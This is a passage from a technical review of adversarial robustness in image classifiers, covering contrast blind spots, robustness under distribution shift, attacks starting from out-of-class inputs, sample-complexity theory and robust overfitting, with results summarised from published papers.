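The two explanations also overlap. The network fails beyond 0.3 because its training never required it to resist larger changes, and training images with grey backgrounds would have required that. In this sense the training data do have a gap. Randomly changing α and β during training might fill it, but another 60,000 digits on black backgrounds probably wouldn't.

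Zhang and colleagues use the attack to argue more broadly that adversarial training is unlikely to scale to high-dimensional data, because no practical training set can cover all the valid images. They accept that adding altered images to the training set might remove some blind spots, but say that nobody could list every possible input. The claim may be true of photographs, but the MNIST experiment is weak evidence for it because the missing variation can be described with two numbers.

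### Retraining on changed images

Changes to the images affect robustness even when the training set changes in the same way, so poor coverage can't be the full explanation. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered whole datasets in ways that left the pictures recognisable, then trained and tested new networks on the altered versions.

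They begin with a theoretical example. Each input is a list of d numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one problem, the label depends on whether the first number is above one half. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change the label given by a perfect classifier only if that number is within ε of one half, which is true of a fraction 2ε of inputs. In another problem, the label depends on whether the average of all the numbers is above one half. The attacker can shift the average by ε, but an average of many random numbers is rarely that far from one half to begin with. Ding and colleagues prove that the attacker succeeds on at least

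```
1 - 1/(4dε²)
```

of the inputs. With the dimensions and budget of CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255), the attacker succeeds on about 6% of inputs in the first-number problem and at least 92% in the average problem. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unattacked inputs in either case, and an invertible transformation can turn one problem into the other.

For their experiments, Ding and colleagues smoothed the MNIST digits, which adds grey pixels around the strokes. They also pushed CIFAR-10 pixel values away from 0.5 and towards 0 or 1, which they call saturation:

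```
new value = 0.5 + 0.5 · sign(2x - 1) · |2x - 1|^(2/p)
```

A level of p = 2 leaves the image unchanged. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.91 at p = 16 and 0.52 at p = 1.

| Version of the dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to black and white | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, strongest smoothing | 99.0% | 83.1% |
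| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |

Saturation almost doubled robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the clean accuracy of ordinary networks fell by only about two points. The attack budget stayed at 8/255, but saturation had moved most pixel values farther apart, so attacks within that budget could be less effective. Brightening and darkening CIFAR-10 images with gamma correction, a standard exposure adjustment, also changed robust accuracy considerably after retraining.

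Changing a dataset can make it harder to classify but easier to defend. Using the same settings as for MNIST, Ding and colleagues measured 65.3% robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST after adversarial training. When they replaced each item of clothing with a black-and-white outline, robust accuracy rose to 86.6%, although the clean accuracy of ordinary training fell from 92.7% to 88.3%.

Another of their experiments used the same contrast change as the blind-spot attack, with β = 0. Retraining on MNIST images with α between 0.93 and 0.97 gave a robust accuracy of 94.6% to 95.5%, compared with 95.1% on the original images. When they rounded the digits to black and white before setting α = 0.79, robust accuracy was 98.5%, still at the full budget of 0.3. At nearly the same contrast, α = 0.8, Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded on 94.85% of images against a network that hadn't trained on such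 images.

Lower contrast therefore doesn't necessarily make the digits hard to defend. At α = 0.79, an attacker can raise black pixels to about 0.41 and lower white ones to about 0.60, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. A network can learn such a threshold if its training images require it, which supports the view that the original training set was missing something. The comparison isn't exact, since the networks and attacks differed and the digits at α = 0.79 had been purely black and white before their contrast was lowered.

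Ding and colleagues tested two other explanations. One is that a grey background gives the attacker more possible perturbations, because pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. To check this, they let attacks push pixels outside the legal range. Robust accuracy stayed at 95.1% on the original MNIST images and hardly changed on most other versions, so the additional perturbations are unlikely to explain the blind-spot results. The other explanation is the distance between classes, which shrinks when contrast falls. But networks trained on smoothed digits were less robust (89.6% to 91.3%) than networks trained on lower-contrast digits with the same distance between classes. They say they have no definitive explanation for the sensitivity.

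### A control experiment

To separate the effect of poor coverage from that of a larger effective budget, researchers could attack digits with unfamiliar shapes but pure black backgrounds and pure white strokes, such as digits in unusual typefaces or rotated digits rounded to black and white. They would keep only the images that the network classifies correctly and that people can read as easily as ordinary test digits, then attack them with a budget of 0.3. If poor coverage weakens the network, the attack's success rate should rise well above 9.7%. If only the effective budget matters, the rate should stay close to 9.7%, because no pixel starts any closer to the threshold.

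*Ensemble Adversarial Training* ran the closest existing test, rotating MNIST digits by 20° before attacking them with a budget of 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' network misclassified fewer than 5% of the rotated digits before the attack, but its accuracy under attack was only 65%. Also flipping five random pixels in each rotated image lowered accuracy under attack to below 50%.

This is some evidence that unfamiliar shapes reduce robustness even without a grey background, though much less than the larger contrast changes do. But rotating a small image usually blurs the edges of the strokes, and thresholds protect the resulting grey pixels least. The network that only rounds its inputs also fell to 65%, so the blurred edges may account for much of the drop.

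## What happens under ordinary shifts in the data, and on inputs that belong to no class?

Adversarially trained networks lose much of their robust accuracy when the test images differ from the training images in ordinary ways, such as fog or a new source of photographs. The average drop on CIFAR-10 is about 18 percentage points. The networks misclassify more of the shifted images even without an attack, and attacks succeed more often on the images the networks classify correctly. On inputs that belong to no class, such as random static, an attacker can often make a network return a label the attacker has chosen.

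### Shifting the image, then attacking it

A tester can add fog to a photograph of a lorry, then attack the foggy photograph within the usual budget. The fog doesn't count towards the budget, just as the contrast change doesn't in a blind-spot attack. The network passes only if it still classifies the photograph as a lorry after both steps. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ran this test on 706 networks, nearly all trained to resist attacks.

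They used 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog, lower contrast and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They also replaced the test set with four others that have the same classes. For CIFAR-10, two of the replacements contain new photographs from the same collection as the originals, another contains shrunken ImageNet photographs, and the last contains shrunken artistic renditions. The ImageNet replacements include ObjectNet, which varies the background, rotation and viewpoint of each object, and ImageNet-A, which is made up of pictures that several networks had misclassified. The overall score gives the corruptions and the replacement test sets equal weight, so one replacement set counts almost four times as much as one kind of corruption.

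Li and colleagues used an attack called MM5 instead of AutoAttack, which would take too long on so many altered test sets. MM5 is about 32 times as fast, and its results on the original images differed from AutoAttack's by an average of 0.16 points.

Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, 20 on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 budget, and 27 on ImageNet. (The paper's introduction gives 18, 31 and 24 points, but those figures also include unfamiliar kinds of attack on unshifted images.) Some shifts caused much larger drops. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy fell by 38 points for artistic renditions, 32 for lower contrast and 30 for fog. Fog and low contrast both bring pixel values closer together, which helps the attacker, as it did with the low-contrast digits.

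The table shows five individual networks. The attack success rates are calculated from the published averages, so they are approximate.

| Network | Clean accuracy, original → shifted | Robust accuracy, original → shifted | Attack success, original → shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust CIFAR-10 network tested | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 24% → 42% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% → 66.5% | 52.6% → 31.6% | 38% → 52% |
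| A fast form of adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 83.3% → 64.9% | 43.3% → 25.3% | 48% → 61% |
| Most robust ImageNet network tested | 78.9% → 45.8% | 59.8% → 23.6% | 24% → 49% |
| CARD-Deck, trained for corruptions, CIFAR-10 | 96.5% → 83.5% | 1.0% → 0.5% | 99% → 99% |

Roughly half of the most robust CIFAR-10 network's 26-point drop in robust accuracy comes from ordinary mistakes on the shifted images, and half from attacks that succeed more often. If attack success had stayed at 24%, robust accuracy would have fallen only to about 58%. For the most robust ImageNet network, ordinary mistakes account for about two thirds of the drop.

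The higher attack success fits the trend that Zhang and colleagues found within single test sets, but distance from the training data may not be the cause. Heavy blur can make an image ambiguous as well as unfamiliar, and the images in ImageNet-A were chosen because networks misclassify them.

### Does ordinary robust accuracy predict shifted robust accuracy?

A network's robust accuracy on the original test images usually predicts its robust accuracy on shifted images. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the two scores for each shift. For most shifts, R² was above 0.9, so the line accounts for more than 90% of the variation between networks. They report that Croce and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern in 39 CIFAR-10 networks under three shifts. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy has no evident correlation with robust accuracy on shifted images, so it can't be used to predict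 it.

Networks with higher robust accuracy lose more points under a shift, which Li and colleagues describe as diminishing returns. This is partly because they start from a higher accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the table keeps 63% of its robust accuracy under the shifts and stays 19 points ahead of the network trained with the fast method, which keeps 58%.

Li and colleagues extended their lines to a hypothetical network with 100% robust accuracy on the original images. Under the shifts, it would score 66% on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 71% with the ℓ2 budget and 43% on ImageNet. The line for fog on ImageNet implies that ten more points of robust accuracy on the original images would add only about one point in fog.

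These limits hold only if future methods follow the same lines, and the extrapolation is long, since the best ℓ∞ network for CIFAR-10 scored 70.7%. As a rough check, a line through that network and the one trained with the fast method reaches about 65% at the far end, close to the published estimate. On that line, the RobustBench leader of spring 2026, with 73.71% robust accuracy, would score about 46% under the shifts, but this is an estimate and not a measurement.

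The lines fit less well for noise, fog, low contrast and artistic renditions. The fit gets worse when Li and colleagues leave out the weaker networks, so the networks far from the line are mostly stronger ones. One of them lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and Li and colleagues don't explain why. A developer who expects noisy camera images should therefore test on noisy images.

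An average over severities can also hide a reversal in how two models rank. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that one model's advantage over another may disappear when the same kind of shift becomes slightly stronger.

Li and colleagues also looked for training methods that scored above the line. Variation regularisation, designed to help against unfamiliar attacks, scored 1.7 points above it. Compared with ordinary PGD training, it raised a small network's robust accuracy under the shifts from 30.2% to 31.4%, but lowered its clean accuracy on the original images from 83.4% to 72.9%. Combining adversarial training with a method meant to improve performance on new data distributions lowered robust accuracy under the shifts to 26.2%.

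In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train two or three copies of a network on separate tasks, such as clean images and ℓ∞ attacks, and regularly average their weights. They report that the averaged network transfers well to unseen perturbations, but resisting a new kind of perturbation is different from resisting a familiar attack on a foggy or redrawn picture.

### Corrupted images without an attack

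Many studies of robustness to shifts measure only how many shifted images a network classifies correctly, without also attacking those images. Adding an attack can reverse the ranking of two networks. When Li and colleagues tested CARD-Deck, it ranked first on RobustBench's separate list for common corruptions. It classified 83.5% of the shifted images correctly without an attack, compared with 64.6% for a small network with PGD training. Under attack, CARD-Deck scored 0.5% and the PGD-trained network scored 30.2%.

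Corruptions such as snow and blur aren't chosen to fool a particular network, and a network can learn to handle them while remaining easy to fool on purpose. A claim that a model is "robust to distribution shift" is therefore little evidence that it resists attacks, unless someone has attacked the shifted images.

### Attacks that start from inputs of no class

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked image classifiers using inputs that, unlike a photograph of a lorry in fog, have no correct label. For each training dataset, they took starting images from five other sources. For CIFAR-10 networks, these were MNIST digits, ImageNet, another photograph collection called VOC12, 10,000 random photographs from the internet, and Gaussian noise. They chose pictures whose subjects didn't overlap with the training classes.

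Every label is wrong for an input that belongs to no class, so an attack can't be judged by whether it causes a wrong label. Sehwag and colleagues therefore used targeted attacks. They picked a random label other than the network's current answer, and counted a success only if PGD made the network return that label. Forcing a specific label is harder than causing any error, so success rates on ordinary test images are lower than the ones earlier sections gave for untargeted attacks.

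The experiments kept the usual kind of limit on the perturbation, even for images of static, where nobody would notice a larger change. The limit makes it possible to measure how close a successful attack lies to an arbitrary starting point. It also preserves the content of meaningful pictures, which matters if an attacker wants a harmless picture to still look harmless.

The table gives the success rates for random targets. "Convex relaxation" is the provable defence that Wong and Kolter introduced.

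| Starting images | CIFAR-10, adversarial training (8/255) | CIFAR-10, convex relaxation (8/255) | MNIST, adversarial training (0.3) | MNIST, convex relaxation (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own test set | 22.9% | 15.1% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| MNIST | 5.1% | 3.9% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | – | – | 97.6% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 23.4% | 97.2% | 72.1% |
| VOC12 | 54.9% | 26.4% | 99.3% | 68.7% |
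| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 19.8% | 95.4% | 58.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 29.1% | 100% | 79.0% |

For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the attack's success rate rises from 22.9% on test images to 87.9% on noise. For the network trained with convex relaxation, it rises from 15.1% to 29.1%, but this result is harder to interpret because Sehwag and colleagues trained the network at 2/255 and attacked it at 8/255. Training it at 8/255 would have left only 27.1% clean accuracy. The MNIST network trained with convex relaxation is a fairer test because the training and attack budgets were both 0.1, and there the success rate rises from 0.6% to 79.0%. As with the contrast changes, none of these results contradicts a proof of robustness.

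The MNIST networks do especially badly. Photographs and noise contain many grey pixels, which an attacker can push across the thresholds in Mądry and colleagues' network. That probably explains part of the result, though Sehwag and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Distance from the training data can't explain the whole pattern. A handwritten digit looks nothing like a CIFAR-10 photograph, yet attacks that start from digits succeed only 5.1% of the time, less often than attacks on CIFAR-10's own test images. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that the structure of the digits is responsible, but they report no experiment that tests this.

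The starting image also affects how hard an attack is. To make a network classify a dog as a frog, an attacker has to overcome the evidence for "dog" as well as add evidence for "frog". Static contains little evidence for any class, which may make some of these attacks easier on any network, with or without adversarial training. In a test of a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, Sehwag and colleagues needed an average ℓ2 perturbation of 1.24 for CIFAR-10 images and 1.00 for ImageNet images.

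The choice of target matters even more. When the target was the label the network rated least likely, instead of a random one, the success rate of attacks fell from 87.9% to 7.1% starting from noise and from 22.9% to 5.1% starting from ordinary test images, so most of the gap between the two disappeared. At double the budget, however, attacks reached the least likely label every time from noise, compared with 48.6% of the time from test images.

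### Fooling the detectors

A system that may receive any picture needs a way to reject the ones it can't classify. A common method is to reject an input if the network's confidence is below a threshold. Sehwag and colleagues attacked two detectors of this type, each set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images.

One detector, ODIN, slightly changes the input to raise the network's confidence, then divides all the class scores by 1,000 before computing the probabilities. These changes are meant to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The other detector uses a network trained to give all classes equal probability on synthetic images from a generator.

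The detector ODIN caught more than 78% of the inputs from every source without an attack. With adversarial perturbations of 8/255, it missed between 69% and 82% of the digits and photographs, and at 16/255 it missed at least 97%. It still caught all the attacked noise at 8/255, but missed almost all of it when used with a different network.

The second detector resisted attack better. With perturbations of up to 8/255, it missed between 42% and 47% of the photographs, 21% of the noise and 5% of the digits. Even attacks with no limit on the perturbation sometimes failed. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network gives the attack uninformative gradients, in which case a better attack might succeed more often. Neither detector used an adversarially trained network, so these tests don't show how well adversarial training and a detector would work together.

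### Adding a background class

Sehwag and colleagues also gave the CIFAR-10 network an eleventh class, "background", for pictures that belong to none of the original ten. They filled it with 5,000 pictures from another dataset, as many as each CIFAR-10 class has, and used adversarial training on all the classes. To succeed, an attack now had to avoid the background class and produce the chosen target. The table gives success rates at 8/255.

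| Pictures in the background class | Attacks from ImageNet | From VOC12 | From internet photographs | From noise | From CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No background class | 44.9% | 54.9% | 46.3% | 88.6% | 22.9% |
| MNIST | 42.9% | 51.2% | 45.4% | 72.2% | 24.4% |
| ImageNet | 7.4% | 36.3% | 34.7% | 0% | 21.2% |
| VOC12 | 15.8% | 32.2% | 33.1% | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Internet photographs | 39.1% | 54.5% | 0.9% | 42.3% | 23.2% |
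| All four, with a background class for each | 8.6% | 31.6% | 1.3% | 0% | 21.1% |

(The paper gives 88.6% for noise in this comparison and 87.9% in its main results.)

Adding a small sample of ImageNet to the training set helped against attacks that started from other kinds of images, and stopped every attack that started from noise, even though the training set contained no noise. Adding MNIST digits hardly helped against attacks that started from photographs. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, by at most 1 percentage point with one extra dataset and by 3.1 points with all four.

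The protection is incomplete, though. Even with VOC12 pictures in the background class, attacks that started from VOC12 pictures succeeded 32.2% of the time. When Sehwag and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255, these attacks succeeded 80.2% of the time against the network trained on all four sources. They describe robustness to every possible unfamiliar input as the main unsolved problem.

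### Why confidence can grow with distance

Rejecting low-confidence inputs works only if confidence falls as inputs get farther from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in ReLU networks, a very common type, confidence eventually rises instead.

A ReLU network is built from linear operations and rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero. These units divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the same units stay above zero, so the whole network is linear apart from a constant.

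Start at an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it away from the origin along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Because there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the class scores follow

```
f(αx) = α · Vx + a
```

where the matrix V and the list a no longer change. Each class's score now changes at a constant rate. The class whose score rises fastest gets farther and farther ahead of the others, and its probability approaches 100%.

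The proof requires each class to have a different row in V, so that no two scores change in the same way throughout a region. Two classes can still tie for the fastest rise in some directions, but these are so rare that the theorem covers almost every direction.

A network with one input, z, and two classes is enough to show the effect. Suppose the training frogs are near z = 0 and the training ships are near z = 2, and let the score for "ship" minus the score for "frog" be

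```
g(z) = -2 + 2 · max(0, z) - 1.5 · max(0, z - 2)
```

The probability of "ship" is 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

| z | g(z) | Probability of "ship" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 20 | 11 | 99.998% |

The network is much more confident at z = 20, where it has no training data, than at z = 2, among the training ships. Beyond z = 2, the difference in scores is 1 + 0.5z, which grows without limit as z increases. To the left of 0, the difference stays at −2, so the network remains 88% confident in "frog" however far z moves. This is the theorem's exception, in which both scores change in the same way. Hein and colleagues think it would hardly ever occur in a normally trained network.

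Dividing the scores by a large number, as ODIN does, only shifts the effect to a larger z. This network reaches 99.9% confidence at about z = 12, or at about z = 13,800 if it first divides its scores by 1,000.

Radial basis function networks behave differently, because each training example's effect on the class scores fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so a two-class network gives each class a probability near 50%. Adversarial training doesn't change the architecture of a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies.

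The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a limited range and so an image can't be moved endlessly far from the origin. Hein and colleagues checked what happens in practice by scaling up random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10. After they clipped the pixel values back to the legal range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images for each of the four datasets they tried.

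They reduced the problem by training on noise. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5% on their noise images, and an attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 raised this to nearly 100%. Training the network to give equal probabilities on noise reduced average confidence on unaltered noise to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, but the attack still raised it to 98.5%. When they instead trained on the worst point near each noise image, as in adversarial training, confidence under attack was only 11.2%, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. But multiplying noise by a large enough number still produced 99.9% confidence, as the theorem predicts.

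### What counts as a failure without a correct label?

Static belongs to none of a ten-class network's classes, so an attacker who changes its label from "truck" to "frog" doesn't make the network less accurate. The 87.9% success rate therefore measures how often the attacker can control the answer, not how often a right answer becomes wrong. It is consistent with the robust accuracy reported for CIFAR-10, because ordinary adversarial training doesn't train the network to give any particular output on static.

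Control matters when something depends on the answer. So does confidence, if a system uses it to decide when to reject an input or consult a person. Sehwag and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 93% on test images it classified correctly and 52% on unaltered noise. A threshold of 80% would separate those two averages. On noise that they had successfully attacked, the average was 86%, above the threshold. (Averages don't show how many individual images would get through.)

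Some systems have a correct answer even for unfamiliar inputs. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content-moderation service from Clarifai, which sorts pictures into "safe", "suggestive", "explicit", "gore" and "drugs". They started with 30 pictures of digits, clothing and noise, all of which the service had labelled "safe". Using only the service's outputs, they altered the pictures so that it put every one into each of the other four categories, with about 3,000 queries on average. These labels are errors, since a picture of a shirt, for example, isn't gore. An attacker with many fake accounts could upload such pictures in bulk and leave human moderators to sort through them.

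A traffic-sign recognition system should ignore anything that isn't a traffic sign. Sehwag and colleagues printed custom signs that weren't real traffic signs and showed them to one such system under varied physical conditions. In 95.2% of cases, the system classified them as the traffic sign the researchers had chosen.

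## How much training data would robustness need, and does adding data help?

If adversarially trained networks are weakest where training examples are scarce, more examples should make them more robust. On CIFAR-10, adding half a million images raised one network's robust accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. But no dataset could include an image close to every possible photograph, so a robust network also has to generalise to images that aren't close to any training image.

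### Covering the data with balls

Suppose adversarial training makes a network correct throughout the ε-ball around every training image, but outside those balls the network could do anything. The network would be safe everywhere only if the balls covered all the data. In two dimensions, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05 is a square with sides of 0.1, so 100 balls cover a square with sides of 1. A cube with sides of 1 needs 1,000 balls, and each further dimension multiplies the number by ten.

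Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images in one CIFAR-10 class have about 20 intrinsic dimensions, though their method tends to underestimate. Covering a 20-dimensional cube of side 1 takes 10²⁰ balls of radius 0.05, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. One such ball around each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would cover at most one part in 2 × 10¹⁵ of the cube. Covering the whole cube with 50,000 balls would require a radius of at least 0.29. Real images don't fill a cube, so these numbers only illustrate how fast the amount of data needed grows with dimension.

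The calculation is a worst case because it assumes that a network learns nothing about the space between the balls. Ordinary networks do learn about that space, since they label about 95% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly even though few of those images lie in a small ball around a training image. Robustness can also extend beyond the balls. In the earlier example with training points at −1 and +1, the two balls contained 60% of the data, but the classifier that switched at 0 withstood every attack within the budget.

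### What balls alone can guarantee

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proved that an idealised version of adversarial training can need far more examples than a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. They treat each class as a manifold and ask for a classifier that is correct within ε of every point on it. Their version of adversarial training guarantees the right label only within a distance r of each training example, where r is half the gap between the classes.

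Imagine two flat, parallel sheets, one for each class, two units apart, so that r = 1. An attacker takes a point on one sheet and moves it by ε towards the other. Let δ be the distance along the sheet from the original point to the nearest training example. By Pythagoras, the attacked point is √(ε² + δ²) from that example. Training in balls protects the point only if this distance is at most 1, which requires

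```
δ ≤ √(1 - ε²)
```

The nearest-neighbour classifier is right as long as the attacked point is closer to that example than to anything on the other sheet, which is at least 2 − ε away. This requires only

```
δ ≤ 2 · √(1 - ε)
```

With ε = 0.5, the largest permitted distances are 0.87 for training in balls and 1.41 for the nearest-neighbour classifier. This difference applies in every direction along the sheet, so if the sheets have 20 dimensions, training in balls needs about (1.41/0.87)²⁰, or 18,000, times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier. In k dimensions, the factor is always at least 2^(k/2).

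Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state that their result assumes correctness inside the balls is the only guarantee. A real network's output can't change arbitrarily as soon as an input leaves a ball, because the same weights determine its output everywhere. The theorem therefore shows that the adversarial training objective doesn't ensure robustness with a realistic amount of data, though a trained network could still be robust. It also doesn't make nearest-neighbour classifiers a good choice for photographs, where pixel distance is a poor guide to content.

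*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) proposes replacing the ball around each training example with a Voronoi cell. The cell contains all points closer to that example than to any other, so the cells leave no gaps between training examples.

### The Gaussian model

A different theorem makes no assumption about what happens outside the balls and applies to every possible learning algorithm. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a problem in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs many more. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of d numbers:

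```
x = y · θ + σ · noise
```

The vector θ, which has d entries, is the centre of the positive class, and −θ is the centre of the negative class. The Euclidean length of θ is about √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. Each entry of an example has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d. The learner has to estimate θ from examples.

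Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. The learner sees a single labelled example and uses y · x as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is a true value of ±1 plus noise five times as large. Most of the noise cancels over 10,000 inputs. A new example gets an average score of 10,000 in favour of its correct class, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is wrong far less than 1% of the time.

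The noise doesn't cancel under attack, because an attacker can reduce any linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is about 41,000 here, mostly because of the noise. With ε = 0.25, the attack lowers the average score of 10,000 by about 10,200, and the classifier gets about half of the examples wrong.

If the learner averages four examples, the noise that the attacker exploits in each weight halves. The same attack now lowers the score by only about 5,400, and the classifier withstands it on more than 99% of examples. The extra examples barely change clean accuracy, which was already close to 100%.

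Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number n of examples needed for robust learning lies in the range

```
c · ε²√d / log d   ≤   n   ≤   C · ε²√d
```

for constants c and C, when ε isn't too small. With fewer examples than the lower limit, any algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%, no better than giving every input the same label. With more than the upper limit, simple averaging brings the robust error down to 1%. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. √d is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, but these aren't estimates of how many times more photographs a network needs, since the theorem leaves the constants open and photographs aren't two Gaussian clouds.

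To prove the lower limit, Schmidt and colleagues consider a learner that has seen n examples and whose best estimate of θ is a list m. To this learner, new positive examples are scattered around m and new negative ones around −m. If no entry of m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes are then scattered around zero, and no learner can tell them apart. With few examples, the noise hides most of θ, and the entries of m are only about √n/σ in size. Since σ² is about √d, the entries stay within the attacker's limit of ε until n reaches roughly ε²√d. The logarithm appears in the bound because even the largest of the d entries must be within that limit.

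The theorem is a reason to collect more data, because enough data makes a classifier both accurate and robust in the Gaussian model, whereas no amount of data could make an accurate classifier robust in the example by Tsipras and colleagues.

The √d gap depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs in which each number is either +1 or −1. A classifier that rounds each number to the nearer value undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is again enough for robust learning. MNIST is similar because its pixels are nearly black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues built fixed thresholds into an MNIST network, it needed far fewer training images to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

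Their experiments on photographs agree qualitatively with the theory. A wide residual network learned to withstand PGD attacks on essentially all of CIFAR-10's training images but on only 47% of the test images. On SVHN, which contains more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

### Robust overfitting

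A network can also lose robustness on test images while still gaining it on training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call this robust overfitting. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and reduced the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% soon after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

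They found the same pattern on every dataset they tried. The table gives robust accuracy on test images for ℓ∞ attacks.

| Dataset | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

(The ImageNet figure for the end of training is rough, because accuracy varied a lot from one epoch to the next.)

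Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would miss the problem. A stronger attack on the training images wouldn't reveal it either, because the network resists attacks on those images. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, PGD exposes the failure even on training images.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the 56.6% originally reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, it scored only 49.4%. Much of the apparent progress in training methods up to 2020 had therefore come from early stopping.

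Using the test images to choose when to stop training would be a form of cheating, so Rice and colleagues also set aside 1,000 training images for that choice. A smaller network stopped this way reached 53.1% robust accuracy, close to the 53.3% of its best epoch on the test set. Penalizing large weights, hiding random patches of the training images and blending pairs of images were all less effective, when training ran to the end, than stopping early. Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted.

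Rice and colleagues don't fully explain the effect. Memorisation probably contributes, since Lee and colleagues later saw robust accuracy fall when their network began to fit the hardest 10,000 training images. In the covering picture, a network can become robust inside the balls around its training images in ways that don't improve robustness between them, or even reduce it.

### Half a million unlabelled images

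Of the remedies that Rice and colleagues tried, only extra images clearly improved on early stopping alone. The images came from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019). CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, but most of that collection shows things outside the ten classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else. They then picked the 50,000 images that best matched each CIFAR-10 class, or 500,000 in all.

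An ordinary classifier guessed the labels for these pictures, and the robust network then trained on them along with the original 50,000 images. The Gaussian model suggests why guessed labels can be good enough. In that model, a single labelled example produces a classifier that labels new inputs with less than 1% error, and the learner needs the other examples mainly to reduce the noise in its weights.

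Rice and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the data by using the same small network and the same kind of adversarial training with and without the extra images. At the best epoch, robust accuracy was 53.3% without the extra images and 59.8% with them. The true gain may be somewhat smaller, because the 59.8% was partly luck. With the extra images, robust accuracy varied widely between epochs and averaged only 52.9% at the end of training.

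The extra images improved clean accuracy much less than robustness. When Carmon and colleagues used them for ordinary training, clean accuracy rose by only 0.4% over the classifier that had guessed the images' labels. This matches the prediction that a dataset can be large enough for accuracy but too small for robustness. The images also helped networks trained to give steady answers under random noise, a defence whose robustness can be proved, raising their certified accuracy by 3–5%.

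In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues (2019) used the same large collection to improve on the best robust accuracy then published for CIFAR-10.

### Generated images

Few datasets have a larger collection of similar pictures to draw on, so developers can instead alter the existing images or generate new ones. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that altering images helps if developers also use weight averaging, although earlier tests, such as those by Rice and colleagues, had suggested that it didn't help. Weight averaging sets the final network's weights to a running average of the weights during training. It works better with altered images because they reduce robust overfitting.

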